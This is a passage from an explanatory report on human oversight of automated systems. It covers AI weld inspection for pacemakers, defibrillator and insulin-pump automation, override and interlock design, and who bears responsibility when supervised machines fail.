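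If Siemens had let its workers add rejections but not cancel them, both groups would have found at least 27 of the 28 defective boards, assuming they had searched just as carefully. But workers could not then have used the heatmap to save good boards that the AI had rejected. The workers who saw the heatmap approved about 7% of the defective boards that the AI had caught, and the others approved 17% or more, so the 5% assumed for the supplier's inspector isn't pessimistic. However, 14% of the boards they inspected were defective, far more than workers normally see, and five AI errors are too few to show how people would respond to other kinds of mistake.

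Senoner and colleagues also tested 113 radiologists on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lung lesions. The AI alone found five of the seven. The radiologists found about 90% of the lesions with or without the heatmap, so the human check caught more lesions than the AI alone, but it also produced many more false alarms. The heatmap made the radiologists less likely to overrule the AI when it was right, but they also corrected slightly fewer of its errors, 50.8% with the heatmap and 57.7% without it.

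Other research on heatmaps is mixed. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that they can help but quite often made no difference or even made performance worse. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, people inspected moulds in a simulated chocolate factory. Highlighting made them faster, but its effect on their errors depended heavily on how accurate the AI and its highlights were. The supplier should therefore be cautious about relying on heatmaps to help its inspector find defects the AI missed. If the AI has missed a crack, its heatmap may well not highlight it.

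*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, a small difference by the usual convention. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and 0.46 better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI.

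Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. In one study they cite, which involved sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. When the same researchers used pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports a similar problem in earlier studies of face matching, where people with AI help never did better than the AI alone.

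The supplier's AI catches 99% of cracks and its inspector perhaps 80%, so these results are a reason not to give the inspector the final say on every case. They are a weaker reason to object to an inspector who can only reject parts. In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. They showed a small gain on average, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss.

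*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and argues that most of them gave people too little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Explanations such as heatmaps were associated with gains when people also found out whether their answers were correct, and with losses when they didn't. The evidence is tentative because it comes from comparing different studies. Providing this feedback also creates a problem for the supplier, since Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search makes people more reluctant to report a rare target. Nearly all of the feedback confirms that they were right to find nothing.

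### Planting known cracks for the inspector

The supplier could give its inspector useful feedback by mixing cases it knows are cracked into the work. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-rays of passengers' bags and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was artificial.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra displays with a known T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the real displays, with no significant increase in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making Ts seem more common, and that the feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

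The students mainly got better at finding the letter the researchers had planted. When they had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. If the supplier plants only long cracks, its inspector may not get any better at finding short ones, and is even less likely to get better at finding unfamiliar defects, which were one of the best reasons for having a person there. The evidence from medicine is also less encouraging, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

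Planting cracked cases works much better when the inspector rechecks fewer cases. For 1% of all the rechecked cases to be cracked, the supplier would have to plant nearly 9,900 a year. If the inspector rechecked only the 10,000 doubtful cases, 93 a year would be enough, or about two a week. This is another reason to recheck only the doubtful cases, and planting cracked ones among them might bring the inspector's catch rate closer to the 80% in the table.

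### Planting known cracks for the AI

Known cracks can test the AI too, and this is the better protection against drift. Suppose the supplier runs ten of them through the station every working day and sounds an alarm if the AI misses at least two. If the AI misses each crack independently with probability *m*, the chance of an alarm that day is

1 − (1 − *m*)¹⁰ − 10*m*(1 − *m*)⁹

The two subtracted terms are the chances of no misses and of exactly one miss. At the 30% miss rate that followed the polishing change, the alarm sounds on 85% of days. At the normal 1% rate, it sounds on 0.4% of days, or about once a year. Sounding the alarm at the first miss would detect the drift slightly sooner but cause about 24 false alarms a year.

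With the alarm set at two misses, the supplier would discover the drift after 1.2 working days on average, after one or two cracked cases had left the factory. If the supplier held each day's cases until the test results were in, even those would usually be stopped. By comparison, an inspector who rechecked every case for the whole two months and caught 80% of the AI's misses would still have let ten cracked cases through. The alarm is slower to detect smaller changes. If the miss rate rose only to 5%, detection would take about 12 working days, but only two or three cracked cases would escape.

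The test cases have to be polished the same way as the rest of production. If the supplier had kept using test cases with the old finish, the AI would have continued to catch them, and the alarm would probably have stayed silent for the whole two months. The cracks also need to be varied, as they did at validation.

Parts with planted cracks could be shipped by mistake. Ten a day come to 2,500 a year, and an AI that misses 1% of them will pass about 25, more than the ten real cracks it passes. The supplier therefore needs a reliable way to remove its test parts, such as a serial number that a separate reader checks after the station. Before removing those 25, it could send them to the inspector without saying what they are, to measure how many of the AI's misses the inspector catches. Even 25 cases would be enough to tell an inspector who catches 80% from one who catches 20%.

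Zanon Diaz and colleagues suggest a check that needs no cracked cases. A model can be designed to output some of the intermediate numbers it calculates from each picture, and engineers can watch for changes in their distribution. The supplier takes about 4,000 pictures a day, and the new polish would alter nearly all of them, so the change might become obvious within hours. The engineers would then know that the welds looked different, but they would still need cracked cases to find out whether the AI had become worse.

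### Where a human check belongs among the safeguards

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, ranks safeguards by priority. Manufacturers should first try to make the design and the manufacturing process inherently safe. Protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process come second, and safety information, with user training where appropriate, comes last.

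Under this order, the supplier should start with the welding machine. If better welding halved the number of cracks, only five a year would get past the AI, even if nobody checked it. The AI, the leak test and the line inspector are all protective measures in manufacturing, and the standard does not rank people above or below machines at that level. A sign warning the inspector about automation bias is harder to classify, because the inspector doesn't use the pacemaker. But like safety information, which comes last in the order, the sign helps only if somebody remembers it at the right moment.

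Zanon Diaz and colleagues interpret the standard as requiring manufacturers to identify how an inspection could fail, including through operator error, lighting and misclassification, and to verify that their safeguards work. The supplier's risk analysis therefore shouldn't assume that an experienced inspector will catch 80% of the AI's misses. The supplier should measure the catch rate under normal working conditions, and again if the job changes.

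The station could also stop itself when the AI misses its second test crack of the day, so that stopping the line doesn't depend on somebody noticing a problem. People would then have to find out what had changed, recall the cases passed since the last good test, and decide when it was safe to restart. This is active work that uses their knowledge of the factory, unlike watching thousands of good welds for a bad one. The inspector should still be able to stop the station by hand, because the test cracks may not reveal the next change.

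## Human override inside devices that act on the patient

How much an override protects patients depends mainly on how quickly the harm occurs. The weld station can hold a doubtful case until somebody has time to look at it, but a device that treats a patient often can't wait. Some implants have to act within seconds while the patient is unconscious, and requiring a person to approve every treatment would make them useless. Other devices adjust a dose every few minutes, and others only advise a doctor.

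### How much time a person has

A person can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

The time until harm depends on the kind of override. If a person must approve a treatment, the time until harm is how long the patient can safely go untreated. If the device treats the patient unless somebody stops it, it is how long a wrong treatment takes to do damage.

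People may have weeks to stop a pacemaker with a cracked case before it reaches a patient. Once moisture gets in and the pacing stops, a patient who depends on the pacemaker may faint within seconds. An override would be useless by then because the circuit it controls would have failed.

Automation can also make problems harder to notice. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment to control it. Such a device might keep a patient's blood pressure steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the blood-pressure alarm never sounds and the nurse may not realise that the patient is getting worse. FDA also warns that users may check less often, lose track of the patient's condition and forget how to adjust the treatment themselves. If a device relies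 on a person to take over in an emergency, FDA expects its maker to allow for that person's reaction time and to verify that users can do what the design requires.

### The implanted defibrillator

An implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD) shocks the heart if it quivers instead of pumping blood, a condition called ventricular fibrillation. The patient usually loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes unless a shock restores the rhythm. Leong, Arnold and Whinnett (2024), in *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*, cite a meta-analysis of three trials in which people who had already had a dangerous heart rhythm were 28% less likely to die with an ICD than with drugs.

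Boersma, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, studied Medtronic's Aurora, whose wire runs under the breastbone instead of through a vein. At its standard settings it works roughly as follows:

1. It measures the time between heartbeats and counts a beat as fast if it comes within 320 milliseconds of the previous one, which is a rate of about 188 a minute.
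2. If 30 of the last 40 beats are fast, it treats the rhythm as fibrillation. Thirty beats take just under ten seconds at that rate, and less in most fibrillation.
3. It charges and delivers a shock.
4. If the dangerous rhythm continues, it shocks again.

A doctor who had to approve each shock would need to see the alert, interpret the recording and reply almost at once, at any hour, for as long as the patient had the device. The patient can't approve a shock while unconscious, so they have to consent before the device is implanted.

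The registry also shows the risk of letting the device act alone. Shocks ended all 61 separate episodes of dangerous rhythm that they treated. But in the first year, about 7.1% of patients received at least one shock they didn't need, compared with 5.9% who received at least one they needed. In 41% of the episodes with unneeded shocks, the device had counted signals from outside the heart as heartbeats. Five of the researchers work for Medtronic, and the patients were younger than most people with ICDs, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

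An unneeded shock can be dangerous as well as painful. In *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!*, Fontoura, Silvestrini and colleagues (2021) describe a 19-year-old whose ICD mistook electrical noise for fibrillation. Two unnecessary shocks then caused real fibrillation, which took four more shocks to treat.

Some wearable defibrillators let a patient who is awake delay a shock by holding down buttons when the alarm sounds. A patient who passes out lets go, and the device delivers the shock. This works because treatment is the default. If the patient had to press a button to receive a shock, the device could not treat someone who was unconscious.

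### Switching a defibrillator off

Clinicians can suspend an ICD's shocks by reprogramming it or by placing a magnet on the chest over it. They do this before some operations, because surgical tools that use electric current can produce signals that look like fibrillation. They may also do it for dying patients, to spare them painful shocks. According to *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a magnet stops an ICD from treating fast rhythms but doesn't stop it from pacing a slow heart. While the magnet is in place, someone has to be ready to treat real fibrillation another way, unless the patient has declined such treatment.

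A magnet does not always stop an ICD from treating fast heart rhythms. In *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025) tested 15 ICDs on a heart simulator. Devices from four manufacturers stopped treating fast rhythms as soon as the magnet was in place, but the seven from Biotronik did not respond to it for five to seven minutes after a clinician had finished reading the device's data. Kreimer and colleagues knew of no earlier report of this delay, from manufacturers or anyone else. A team that checks a Biotronik ICD just before surgery could therefore start operating while the magnet has no effect.

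The Biotronik devices also resumed treatment after eight hours under the magnet. This could save a patient whose surgical team had forgotten to remove the magnet, but it could also give a dying patient the shocks the magnet was meant to prevent. Kreimer and colleagues advise reprogramming the device within those eight hours.

Most human control over an ICD happens in advance, when a doctor chooses how fast a rhythm must be, and how long it must last, before the device responds. *T-wave loop area from a pre-implant 12-lead ECG* describes an older practice in which ICDs generally detected fibrillation after 1 to 2.5 seconds. A recent trial, *Early substrate-based catheter ablation vs. antiarrhythmic drug therapy for ventricular tachyarrhythmias*, recommended waiting 30 seconds for rhythms between 170 and 240 beats a minute, to avoid unnecessary treatment. It kept the manufacturer's shorter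 setting for faster rhythms.

A longer wait before a defibrillator fires spares some patients a shock but delays treatment for others. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, point out that patients who avoid an unnecessary shock never know it, while doctors record every failure to treat a deadly rhythm in detail. A doctor who fears blame may therefore choose too short a wait. Stiles and colleagues want these settings to be guided more by trials and large registries than by individual bad outcomes.

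### Automated insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose. Too much can cause a dangerous low (hypoglycaemia), and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. An automated system typically works in a loop:

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes.
2. An algorithm predicts where the glucose level is heading.
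3. A pump gives more insulin, less or none.
4. The user tells the system about meals and requests the larger doses (boluses) that go with them.

The third step happens up to 288 times a day, including at night, so nobody could approve every adjustment. A single wrong adjustment is small, and the danger comes from many in a row, which leaves time for a person to step in. A dose limit can give them more time.

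Suppose a faulty sensor reads too high, and the pump responds with an extra 0.2 units of insulin every five minutes. If each unit lowers this user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, then 2.5 extra units will take it from a true 180 to a dangerous 55. The pump will have delivered that much in just over an hour, possibly while the user is asleep. If the software allows at most 2 extra units in any four hours, the extra insulin can lower glucose only to about 80 in that time. The user then has hours to notice the fault. (These numbers are invented, and real limits have to allow for how quickly the body uses insulin.)

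Stopping the pump doesn't remove insulin that is already in the body. FDA therefore suggests that limits on total dose count treatment that a device has delivered but the body has not yet responded to. The user can treat low blood glucose with sugar, but only if an alarm or a symptom gives enough warning.

The system needs a fallback mode for when the sensor disconnects. FDA describes a drug pump that switches to a preset rate and notifies the user of what has happened, how much drug it has given and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the pump should prompt the user to enter any doses they gave in the meantime. Otherwise the algorithm might give insulin for high blood sugar that the user has already treated.

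Manual control also carries risks. *Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children* reports one episode of severe low blood sugar during an extension study of the Omnipod 5 insulin system, after someone requested a bolus for a child who then did not eat and vomited. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* followed people for a year after they started using the same system and reports seven adverse events in which users chose the wrong mode or gave boluses incorrectly. Episodes of severe low blood sugar still fell from eight in the year before to three, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the system caused the drop.

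Automated insulin delivery still requires human intervention. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* found eight cases of ketoacidosis across six trials, seven of them among young people using automated systems. The estimated rate was about twice as high with automation, but this is based on only eight cases. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* found that ketoacidosis in trials was consistently attributed to failures of the tubing set or improper use of the system, rather than to the algorithm. If the tube is blocked, the algorithm can increase the dose, but no insulin will reach the patient until somebody replaces the tube.

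Alarms are supposed to prompt a person to step in, but too many make people less likely to respond. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* surveyed 838 users of diabetes technology and found that 49% of people using automated mode had alarms several times a day, compared with 35% of those who ran their pumps manually. About 60% of the automated group still said the alarms were often or always effective.

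### Software that advises a clinician

Most AI in medicine doesn't treat patients directly. Radiology accounts for 78% of the AI-enabled devices counted in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. A radiologist who disagrees with a program about a possible tumour can usually look again, ask a colleague or order another scan. Nothing happens to the patient until a clinician decides to act.

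If a surgical navigation system such as TruDi shows an instrument in the wrong place, the surgeon may have only seconds before the tip reaches an artery. But the surgeon can usually stop moving the instrument and check its position against another view. The system should make that check easy and warn the surgeon when its position estimate is uncertain.

Time to disagree with the software helps only if the clinician can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and the evidence for judging that is often poor. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for only half of the devices at the time of approval. For a quarter, they stated that they had done none. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials.

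These gaps may matter for recalls. In June 2026, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reported that regulators had formally withdrawn few of the devices, but that missing information about clinical performance was among the factors most strongly associated with a higher risk of voluntary recall. The association doesn't prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls, since manufacturers that skip studies may also be careless in other ways.

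Recall data can't show how well human override works. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted manufacturers' explanations into categories such as measurement errors, lost or delayed functions and physical hazards. None of its categories covers whether a clinician noticed the error or had time to correct it. The paper also counted each pairing of a recall with a device as a separate event, so its totals are not counts of injured patients.

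### Limits, interlocks and logs

Where people react too slowly, engineers have to build the protection into the device. The main international standard for these designs is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 60601-1-10. The current text, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), covers controllers that use neural networks as well as simpler ones, and warns that the usual methods of validating software may not be enough for them. Work on a second edition began in January 2026, according to *Medical electrical equipment*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN.

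FDA recommends following the standard. Its own guidance isn't binding, and FDA has added a notice directing manufacturers to the quality rules that took effect in February 2026. FDA says parts of the guidance may apply to pacemakers and other implants, which may need further precautions. FDA doesn't give specific advice on machine learning in the guidance, but it asks manufacturers to describe how they trained a model and whether the data represent the intended patients.

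A hard limit restricts what the controller can do, even if its calculation is wrong. FDA's examples include limits on the dose, the total dose over time and how fast the dose can change. A machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, about the level in air.

An interlock stops the treatment when a measurement crosses a threshold. IEC gives the example of a pump that stops an opioid infusion if the patient's blood oxygen falls too low. Under the standard, this isn't closed-loop control, because the pump only stops. If it also restarted the drug when the oxygen recovered, it would be a closed-loop controller and would have to meet the standard. An interlock protects best if it doesn't depend on the same sensor and software as the controller, as the Therac-25's lack of independent interlocks showed. An interlock can also stop a treatment wrongly,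 for example when an oxygen sensor slips off a finger and the patient loses pain relief.

No single safe state suits every device. The weld station can stop, but an insulin pump can't stop for long, and a pacemaker may have to keep pacing even when part of it has failed. Boston Scientific's Safety Mode, which could itself interrupt pacing, shows that manufacturers have to test a fallback as thoroughly as normal operation.

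The standard also requires a log that includes the target, the controller's output, the patient measurement it controls and any others it uses. FDA suggests adding mode changes, user inputs and the number of times a clinician intervened. With such a log, an investigator could tell whether the algorithm, a bad sensor or a bolus without a meal caused an insulin user's low blood sugar.

### When to require an override

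Lawmakers should require a person to approve a device's treatment beforehand only if the patient can safely wait and that person has a real chance of spotting a mistake. Many treatments don't meet both conditions and need a different safeguard.

| Situation | Suitable rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient can wait, and a clinician can check the advice against other information | Require a person's approval | AI that recommends a biopsy |
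| Treatment must continue, but mistakes build up slowly | Require a way to pause or take over, and limit the doses that software or users can give | Automated insulin |
| The patient would die or suffer serious harm before anyone could respond | Allow control only in advance, through settings and planned suspension | Implanted defibrillator |

The limits in the second row apply to people as well as software. An insulin user should be able to pause automatic dosing quickly, but shouldn't be able to remove the maximum dose limit with one tap. The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine had a similar flaw, because operators could continue treatment after some errors by pressing a single key.

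A single device can belong in more than one row. A doctor has weeks to decide how an ICD should respond to a fast rhythm, but nobody has time to approve each shock. A way to suspend treatment for surgery or at the end of life should be mandatory, because clinicians and patients have good reasons to use it and time to plan for it. It also has to work as they expect, so manufacturers should tell clinicians about any delay before a magnet takes effect and any automatic return to treatment.

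### Who answers for a device that nobody can stop

Critics may object that if nobody can override a device, nobody is answerable for what it does. A patient who receives a needless shock can't question the person who ordered it, because nobody ordered it. The people who shaped the decision may have done so years earlier, without knowing how the patient's heart would change.

The manufacturer, doctor and clinic still owe the patient an explanation after a shock. The manufacturer can explain how the ICD tells noise from a heartbeat, and the doctor can explain why it waits as long as it does before delivering a shock. The clinic can say whether it checked the device and followed up any warnings. If the log shows that noise from a damaged wire caused the shock, an investigator can ask when the damage first appeared in the data and who received that data.

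Sometimes a patient will get a needless shock even though the manufacturer tested the device well and the doctor chose sensible settings. Like an expected miss at the weld station, such a shock comes from a known risk that may have been worth taking. If a doctor had to supervise every shock, they could be blamed for the needless ones but couldn't intervene in time to prevent them.

However, a setting chosen in advance may suit the patient at 50 but be wrong at 60, just as the supplier's AI became unreliable when the polish changed. The clinic should therefore review the settings at follow-up visits and after any major change in the patient's health, and record who chose them, when and why.

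## When a human supervisor has real control and when they only take the blame

Being present is a poor guide to who controls an automated system. A line inspector can stand beside a weld station all day and have almost no control over what it passes, while a doctor who programs a defibrillator has some control over a shock it gives years later in the doctor's absence. People who write rules for automated systems therefore often ask for "meaningful human control" rather than presence. The phrase became popular in the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments agreed that humans should keep such control but had no detailed account of what it was.

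### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for meaningful human control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

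Both conditions are adapted from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while somebody outside needs help can see the reason to go out but can't act on it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin chose that method himself, so he is responsible for the result.

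A classifier can give the right answers and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well on new pictures, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The supplier's AI would have a similar fault if it had learned to recognise a crack by a glint along the edge, which is a sign of a crack only while the polish stays the same. On this account, the supplier lost control of its AI when the new polish came in, although nobody had changed the AI and the inspector was still standing next to it.

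An expected miss doesn't show that people have lost control of a system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for systems that work by probability, and say that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably such a system must respond. Having control doesn't guarantee good conduct. A supplier that chose a lax limit to save money would have its AI under control and would deserve blame for how it used the AI.

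The tracing condition can fail even when everyone is competent and honest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. In the factory, the vendor's developers may know that reflections cause the AI to make errors but consider this the customer's problem, while the quality manager signs for every batch believing that the AI can detect any crack. The quality manager needs to learn what the developers know, and an extra person on the line would not help much.

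A supervisor also has to find out beforehand whether the system will let them do their duty. Pilots, for example, rely on automatic collision avoidance, so they should check it before they fly, and its designers should make that check possible. If a pilot, through no fault of their own, can't prevent an accident, responsibility may lie with the people who designed or maintained the system. The line inspector can't examine the AI, so on this view an investigator should look to the people who designed or maintained it.

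Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that indirect control of this kind is enough for blame. He is more worried that people who rely on AI will stop seeing its results as their own. Tracing is meant to help with that too, because it requires someone to know, before any harm occurs, that they will have to answer for it.

### What a supervisor needs

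Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of supervision, which they take to be reducing risk. In their view a supervisor is effective only with all four of the following:

- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what happens as a result
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what to do about it
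- self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying alert
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk

A stop button that doesn't work gives a supervisor no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call this a "pseudo-option", and they also use the term when people in a workplace ignore whatever the supervisor does.

They claim that the first three conditions are also what makes someone morally responsible, so an effective supervisor is simply someone who is responsible and has fitting intentions. If that is right, a company can't make an inspector responsible just by naming them in a procedure. It must also give them the power and knowledge. But the equivalence doesn't seem to hold in every case. A quality manager who never asked what might cause the AI to make errors doesn't know enough to prevent a miss caused by drift, and so isn't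 an effective supervisor, but may still be to blame for not asking. The conditions seem better for identifying who could have helped than for deciding who deserves blame.

At the supplier, 1,000,000 cases in 4,000 working hours leaves 14.4 seconds for each. Suppose the inspector sees the AI's verdict but not its score, has an hourly output target, and can pull out individual cases but needs a manager's approval to stop the station.

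| | Line inspector | Quality manager | Validating engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power to act | Can remove a case but not stop the line | Can hold a batch or refuse a new polish | Can fail the AI, or require retests in the report |
| Access to the facts | Sees the weld, but hears nothing about process changes | Knows about the polish but not that reflections matter | Knows the miss rate and can ask the vendor about weaknesses |
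| Self-control | Poor, because the work is so monotonous | Good | Good |
| Fitting intentions | In conflict with the output target | Perhaps in conflict with delivery dates | Perhaps in conflict with pressure to approve the AI |
| Control over an expected miss | Almost none | Little, without a say in the error limit | Some, shared with whoever accepted the 1% limit |
| Control over a drift miss | Little, unless the welds look odd | Yes, by ordering a retest | Yes, by writing a retest rule |

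Fourteen seconds is long enough to glance at a weld, but if the inspector spends a minute on a doubtful one, about three others go past in the meantime. The AI is expected to miss a defect roughly once every 400 hours, and nothing flags the miss. Sterz and colleagues say that supervision is ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person can't help drifting off. By that standard, the fault lies in the job, and replacing the inspector with a more conscientious one would do little to fix it.

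In an expected miss, only the engineer and the managers who accepted the 1% limit had a real choice, because they could have set a limit that let through five cracked cases a year instead of ten. In a drift miss, the engineer or the quality manager could have ordered the retest. The inspector could at most have told one of them that the welds looked strange.

### The person nearest the machine

People in the inspector's position often become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Her argument applies to people who had limited control as well as those who had none.

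One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measured its airspeed. The autopilot can't work without that measurement, so it shut off, and the pilots had to fly the plane without the flight computer's usual protection against stalling. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled.

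The remedy for a stall is to push the nose down, and Elish accepts that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to do it. But neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

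French investigators described several causes, including the frozen sensors, the signals in the cockpit, poor training and the crew's responses, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. A typical report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish thinks the rules encourage this focus on the pilots. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. And an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, so only the pilots were left to blame.

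Validation could have the same effect at the weld station. If the AI misses a crack but stays within its 1% limit, it has worked as validated, and a hurried investigator may conclude that whoever was on shift was at fault.

In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal found Air France and Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter and "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as reported in Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. It fined each company €225,000, a total of about €2,000 for each person killed. According to Airways, the court thought the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks, including the icing and inadequate pilot training. The ruling reversed a 2023 acquittal. Airbus (2026) is appealing, and points out that the public prosecutor's office had taken the opposite position. So operators don't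 always end up with the blame, but in this case it took 17 years to shift it to the companies.

Sometimes the person near the machine is at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The safety driver may also have been watching a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may have deserved some blame, but Elish's objection still applies. Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that usually needs no help and taking over at the last moment.

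Elish offers the Therac-25 as a counterexample. Those accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the operators had had no way of knowing that the machine had gone wrong. A leaking pacemaker is similar in both respects, so newspapers are unlikely to blame the line inspector. The inspector is probably more at risk of blame inside the supplier, where an internal investigation could end with "operator error" and a training course, without adding the missing retest rule.

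### Rules that protect the people who chose the system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes a similar complaint about laws. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by employing somebody to approve everything. Green thinks the stricter rules fail too, because most of the evidence suggests people are bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm. American judges, for instance, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which kept more people in jail.

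Green also argues that these rules do harm, because they reassure the public about systems that may not be safe and move accountability from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match from a facial recognition system. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies had decided that the police should use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers. He argues that an agency that wouldn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

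Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as more mixed. They cite studies in which operators caught a machine's errors, and others that found better ways to divide the work between people and machines. In one design, the machine decides alone when only one answer is plausible, and otherwise gives a person a short list to choose from. This made decisions more accurate on certain tasks.

Many of Green's examples also come from courts and welfare offices, where people disagree about what a good decision is. Green calls it an open question how far better design could improve supervision, and he wants institutions to produce evidence that people can supervise a system before anyone relies on them to do it. A factory can produce that evidence much more easily than a court can, because a weld either has a crack or it doesn't, so the supplier can plant known cracks and count how many the inspector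 finds.

Good evidence that the supervision works would not address his point about accountability, because he thinks leaders would still be held responsible for less. In principle this needn't happen, since several people can be fully responsible for the same harm, and the definition Sterz and colleagues use allows for that. Experiments can test whether the public and juries see responsibility this way.

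### Whom people blame in experiments

Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a car under shared human and machine control killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants put less of the blame on the machine. This supports Green's worry. An inspector who looks at a cracked case and misses the crack could draw blame away from the AI, and from the people who chose it, without making any patient safer.

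Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues of how jurors might judge a doctor who disagrees with AI. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists being sued by patients or their families, one for missing bleeding in the brain and one for missing an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Each radiologist made the same mistake every time, but the verdicts in the brain case differed a great deal.

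| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | About 56% |
| It also found no bleeding | 50% |
| It also found no bleeding, and a stated share of its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

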